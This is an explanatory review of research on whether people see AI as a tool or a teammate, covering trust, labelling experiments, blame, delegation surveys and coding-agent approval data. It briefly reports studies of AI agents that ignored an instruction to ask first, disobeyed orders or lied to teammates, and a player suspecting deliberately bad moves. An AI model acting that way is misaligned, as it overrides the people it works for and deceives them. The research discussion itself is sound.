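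The researchers also built a backpack that shifted on the wearer's back, away from obstacles and towards light. Sixteen blindfolded students wore it and walked towards a lamp and the sound of fireworks. In the last session, the researchers put the sound and the lamp in different places, so the backpack pulled towards something the students could not perceive. They did this to make a very simple machine seem to want something.

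Something similar may have happened in Rush Hour. The player who suspected the AI of choosing wrong moves on purpose was no longer describing a tool. Rozendaal and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people explain a system by its physics or by what it was designed to do, and assume it has beliefs and desires when those simpler explanations stop being useful. When an assistant's moves make no sense for a puzzle solver, people therefore start to guess at its motives. If so, an explanation might help them see it as a tool, though a few interviews about dogs and backpacks can't establish that.

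### Relying on a thing and trusting someone

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust, unlike mere reliance, depends on another person's goodwill, so someone you trust can betray you or let you down. Her example of reliance was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not let down, because they depended only on his habits.

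Mark Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people who say they trust an AI are mostly just relying on it, because AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues instead that to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber does with a rope, and that people can feel betrayed by objects they have come to depend on in this way.

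Lee and See's definition of trust, which most experiments follow, does not require goodwill. A high trust score may therefore mean only that someone expects the system to work, which is enough for studying calibration. The philosophical distinction becomes useful when people react to an AI's conduct as well as its accuracy. In Oh and colleagues' simulated week, for example, trust fell when the agent ignored an instruction to ask first, even though all its work was correct.

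Researchers at the business school INSEAD summarise their theory of such reactions in INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* They agree that trust makes sense only if the other party could have acted differently, but they focus on whether the AI seems to have a choice. In their theory, people mainly consider whether the designer is trustworthy when an AI appears to have little agency, and consider the AI itself when it appears to have a lot. The researchers expect a failure to feel more like a betrayal in the second case.

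Giving an assistant a name and a voice could therefore make it seem more capable and benevolent but also make people more wary of betrayal. The theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger, so a rise or a fall in trust would fit it equally well. A sharper test would be whether the same mistake reduces trust in an AI more when it has a name and a voice than when it doesn't.

### Changing only the label

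Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, tested whether describing the same AI as a tool or a teammate changes how people see it. They asked about 150 people to imagine a day's work in recruitment or science with the AI, described in one of these two ways, and then rate it from 1 (a tool) to 100 (a teammate). Most people saw it as a tool under either description. The average rating was 28 among those who had read about a tool and 31 among those who had read about a teammate, which is not a significant difference.

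People who saw the AI more as a teammate also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.60. Seeing it as a tool had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01), and ratings of the AI as a tool and as a teammate had only a weak negative correlation (−0.21). Seeing the AI as a teammate was strongly correlated with feeling part of a cohesive team (0.80), but this is less informative because the questions overlap. One was about whether the person and the AI formed "a social unit", and another was about whether they had a good relationship.

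Labels may matter more when an employer has made them official. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23 per cent said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to find errors in five budgets or job descriptions. The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers told some managers that the drafts had been produced with an AI tool, others that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee the manager supervised, and others that they came from Alex, a human employee.

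Across all managers, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. The table separates managers by whether their organisation listed AI agents. Review accuracy combines the share of errors managers caught with the share of their flags that were correct.

| Outcome | No listed agents: result with "AI tool" | No listed agents: change with "AI employee" | Listed agents: result with "AI tool" | Listed agents: change with "AI employee" |
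|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.49 | +0.02 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review (%) | 45 | −3 | 50 | +22 |
| Responsibility given to self (%) | 62 | +0.5 | 51 | −9 |
| Responsibility given to the AI (%) | 12 | +2 | 19 | +8 |

In organisations with listed agents, managers reviewed the work of an AI employee, ALEX-3, less accurately and took less responsibility for it. The same managers showed no such decline with a human employee's work, so they were not just treating ALEX-3 like a junior colleague.

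If 23 per cent of the managers in the experiment came from such organisations, these results rest on only about 60 managers per label. The organisations had also chosen whether to list AI agents, so another difference between them could explain the results. Wiles and colleagues checked the managers' own AI use, industry and company size, and none of these produced the same pattern.

Asking for another review can be part of good oversight. The researchers rewarded managers who asked for one after catching fewer than half the errors, and penalised those who asked after catching most of them. A manager who knows they have read less carefully is right to ask for help, but there is a danger that the next reviewer will also read less carefully.

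### Who gets the blame

Vignette studies seem to point the other way on responsibility. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about two bank workers, either both human or one human and one AI, whose loan processing had gone wrong, in most cases by discriminating against applicants or lending irresponsibly. The story did not reveal which of the two was at fault.

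People held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other worker was an AI rather than a person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human. In the last study, they gave themselves 55.6 points when working with an AI and 45.3 when working with a person. Participants also saw the AI as less autonomous, and this statistically accounted for the extra blame, while their beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, so it may not be the cause. Accepting blame is also easier in a story than in a real disciplinary hearing.

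Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared two descriptions of an AI. Both findings could be right if an AI employee attracts more blame than an AI tool but less than a person. We can check this because Wiles and colleagues also included a human employee, Alex. According to their estimates, managers in organisations without listed agents took about 63 per cent of the responsibility for the work of ALEX-3, the AI, and 56 per cent for Alex's, a gap close to the 7 points in the first vignette study. In organisations with listed agents, managers took about 42 per cent for ALEX-3's work and 57 per cent for Alex's.

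People may therefore accept the blame for an AI's mistakes until their employer gives the AI a formal position, and then start shifting it to the AI. The subgroup is too small for much confidence in this pattern, but it would be worrying because an employer can't discipline ALEX-3. One manager told the researchers that a mistake would be "on the technology", although nobody would give the AI a low performance review. Neither research team asked specifically about the company that built the AI, which people would be expected to blame under the INSEAD theory when an AI seems to have little agency.

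### What people say they would hand over

Surveys about imagined tasks show that people want different things from AI in different parts of their lives. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do the whole task. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They wanted AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent.

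On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the automation people wanted averaged 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People were divided on personal finance, wanting no automation in 18.7 per cent of cases and full automation in 17.0 per cent.

People also described how they would want the AI to work. In 77 per cent of answers about appointment scheduling, they wanted the AI to carry out the task itself. In 92 per cent of answers about support during emotional distress, they wanted help or company in working through it, and one person asked for "a sounding board". Stakes alone don't explain this difference, because people also want to talk through minor decisions, yet they want a high-stakes bank transfer done for them. The difference seems to depend on whether taking part is the point of the activity. In the survey's statistical model, people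 who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, whereas worries about privacy made no independent difference.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but the person keeps the final say. The answers support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. About a quarter of respondents asked the AI both to help and to act, but someone who wrote "suggest some hotels and book the cheapest" could fall into that group without keeping any control. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override, though others may have taken that right for granted.

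Trust ratings show more clearly that people want a human involved. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.02 for an AI agent alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an AI together. People trusted the human and AI together more than the AI alone, but only about as much as the human worker.

People seem more willing to call AI a partner at work. Wheeler and colleagues cite a survey by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. In the Rush Hour control group, 17 people preferred a tool, perhaps because a puzzle has no purpose if someone else solves it. The two surveys also asked different questions, so the contrast can't show that workers and players see AI differently.

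According to the review *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, workers' acceptance of AI often peaks when they share responsibility for a task with it. As the AI's share grows, they become less willing to adopt it and more worried about their jobs, even if they think it is useful. They accept more autonomy from the AI once they have seen it perform well, heard colleagues recommend it, or gained a way to override it.

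### What users do with a coding agent

Stated preferences can differ sharply from behaviour. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. One student thought AI was "terrible at math" but had nobody else to ask at two in the morning. People can use an AI heavily because it is convenient, without regarding it as a good tool or a good colleague.

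Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, is some of the best published on what people let an AI agent do. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, with the rate rising from 5 to about 9 per cent, according to JC AI Wiki's *Measuring agent autonomy Anthropic*.

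Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step to supervising the work as a whole, which would explain why they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as growing trust, but adds that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product. People who disliked the agent would also have been less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have liked it more from the start.

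The figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments, which is what calibration requires. They also can't show whether users thought of the agent as a colleague, since people leave tools like washing machines running unattended too.

Later figures make it harder to treat approval as a sign of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. If three in every 100 requests were harmful, a user who refused only those three and a user who refused three at random would both approve 97 per cent, but the second would usually let all three harmful requests through. Anthropic suspects that approval has become a habit. In its tests, auto mode, which lets the agent proceed without asking each time, did at least as well as manual review on every measure.

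Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, so a user who lets the agent run may not have chosen to. Researchers who want to infer trust from usage data will have to look at how people depart from the default, such as by turning approvals back on after a mistake.

### Initiative, manner and length

An assistant that takes the initiative should seem more like a partner, because it decides for itself when to act. In the puzzle experiment, the Timer received higher teamwork ratings, which is consistent with this, but the difference was not significant, and users had set the Timer themselves.

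How an AI communicates may matter too. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Tokadlı and Dorneich in which people found an AI more like a teammate when it gave cues about its actions within the work environment than when it performed separately on a screen. The setting also matters. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* notes that robots tend to remain tools in factories but may seem like partners or friends in teaching and elderly care.

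On longer tasks, users leave more of the goal-setting to the AI. Rozendaal and colleagues use cars to distinguish three levels of help. Power steering assists with an operation, parking assistance can work out the steps towards a goal, and a car that chose its own destination would supply the motive as well. An AI that completes a line of code is like power steering, but one that works for an hour has to set many small goals along the way, even if the user approved its plan first.

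Most delegation is much shorter than that. The median turn in Claude Code (one stretch of work by the agent) lasted about 45 seconds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that only the very longest turns grew quickly, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. None of these sources compared how the same users regarded the agent after a short task and after a long one, so the idea that longer tasks make it seem more like a collaborator is only a guess.

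### Whether a tool has to explain itself

People don't ask a calculator for its reasons, so people who see AI as a tool might want fewer explanations from it. The delegation survey offers some support for this, since only 3.3 per cent of the written answers included a request for sources, reasoning or confirmation that the AI had done something. But the question was about how the AI should perform the task, not about explanations, and nothing had yet gone wrong. Rush Hour players also had little reason to want an explanation before they saw the moves.

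The few people who did ask mostly wanted a way to check the result. One wanted page numbers and a link to the exact place in a document, and also wanted a subscription agent to cancel a service and "show [them] proof that it did". Someone using AI as a tool can be satisfied with such evidence without caring how the AI reached its decision.

A collaborator has to explain different things than a tool does, because each side's next step depends on what the other is doing. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), people working with an AI need to know, among other things, its planned actions, their expected consequences and the uncertainty about them. *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes an experienced factory worker who was helping to train an AI assistant. When the developers asked him to show a bearing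 to the camera, he hesitated and asked, "don't you guys already know what this looks like?" He did not know that they had started training a new model to recognise objects. The developers then added messages to the interface explaining why the assistant needed such help, and users reported less confusion.

Explanations of a collaborator's behaviour can also backfire. *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 156 people about human and AI teammates that broke the rules. An explanation increased trust in an AI that had disobeyed an order but reduced trust in one that had lied. A good reason for disobeying can show that the AI was still pursuing the team's goal, whereas a reason for lying confirms that it meant to deceive. This resembles Baier's distinction, since people seem to judge the AI's intentions towards them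 as well as its competence.

How people see an AI seems to change the kind of explanation they need more than the amount. People who see it as a tool need to know whether the result is right and how to operate it. Those who see it as a collaborator also need to know what it intends and why it has departed from the agreed plan.

The Rush Hour assistant stopped on command, like a tool, but players had to continue from its moves, as they would with a partner. They therefore needed to know what those moves were for, whatever they called the assistant. A researcher could test the effect of the label by giving every player the same solver, calling it a tool for half of them and a teammate for the rest, and charging a cent to see the reason for each move. The number of reasons each group bought would show how much its players wanted explanations.

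### Tools or teammates as a design goal

The argument over whether to build tools or collaborators is older than modern AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces it to two computing pioneers. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider imagined a partnership in which people and computers both contributed to decisions. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to extend human intellect while people stayed in control.

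The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is today's best-known defender of treating AI as a tool. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that designers have wrongly assumed that more automation means less human control. For example, a digital camera sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override the settings. Shneiderman would rather have designers build powerful tools with visible controls than imitate human teammates, because people remain responsible for what computers do. Oren Etzioni similarly says in *Can AI Make the Team*, in Communications of the ACM, that describing AI as a partner is a mistake because it treats AI as human.

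Supporters of human-AI teams argue that advanced systems already notice problems, change their plans and act while their users are busy, so they have to coordinate with those users. Klein, Woods and colleagues argued in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004) that such a system must be predictable, accept direction and help maintain a shared understanding of the task. Designers who think of it as a tool may leave these features out, as the builders of a puzzle solver did when they provided no explanations.

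The two sides disagree more about metaphors than features. Shneiderman also wants predictable systems that people can direct, and Karen Panetta, who argues for partnership in the same article as Etzioni, insists on keeping humans involved in decisions. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes a compromise in which designers think of AI as a sidekick, which can take the initiative but remains subordinate to the hero.

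The metaphor still matters if it changes how people behave. The best evidence here for Shneiderman's concern about responsibility is that some managers reviewed ALEX-3's work less accurately, although this finding comes from one subgroup. The metaphor may also hurt morale. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Harris-Watson warns that employees may resist the word "teammate" or feel that their organisation values them less. The case for teams is better supported on what an AI should tell its user than on what to call the AI.

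Designers can also give an AI the useful habits of a teammate without giving it a teammate's status. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, regardless of its capabilities. An agent could announce its next steps, question a mistaken instruction and work alone for an hour, while the organisation makes a named person answerable for the result. Wiles and colleagues recommend this arrangement for firms that want to put AI on their organisation charts. They also recommend review standards that stop managers from asking for a second opinion instead of reading the work themselves.
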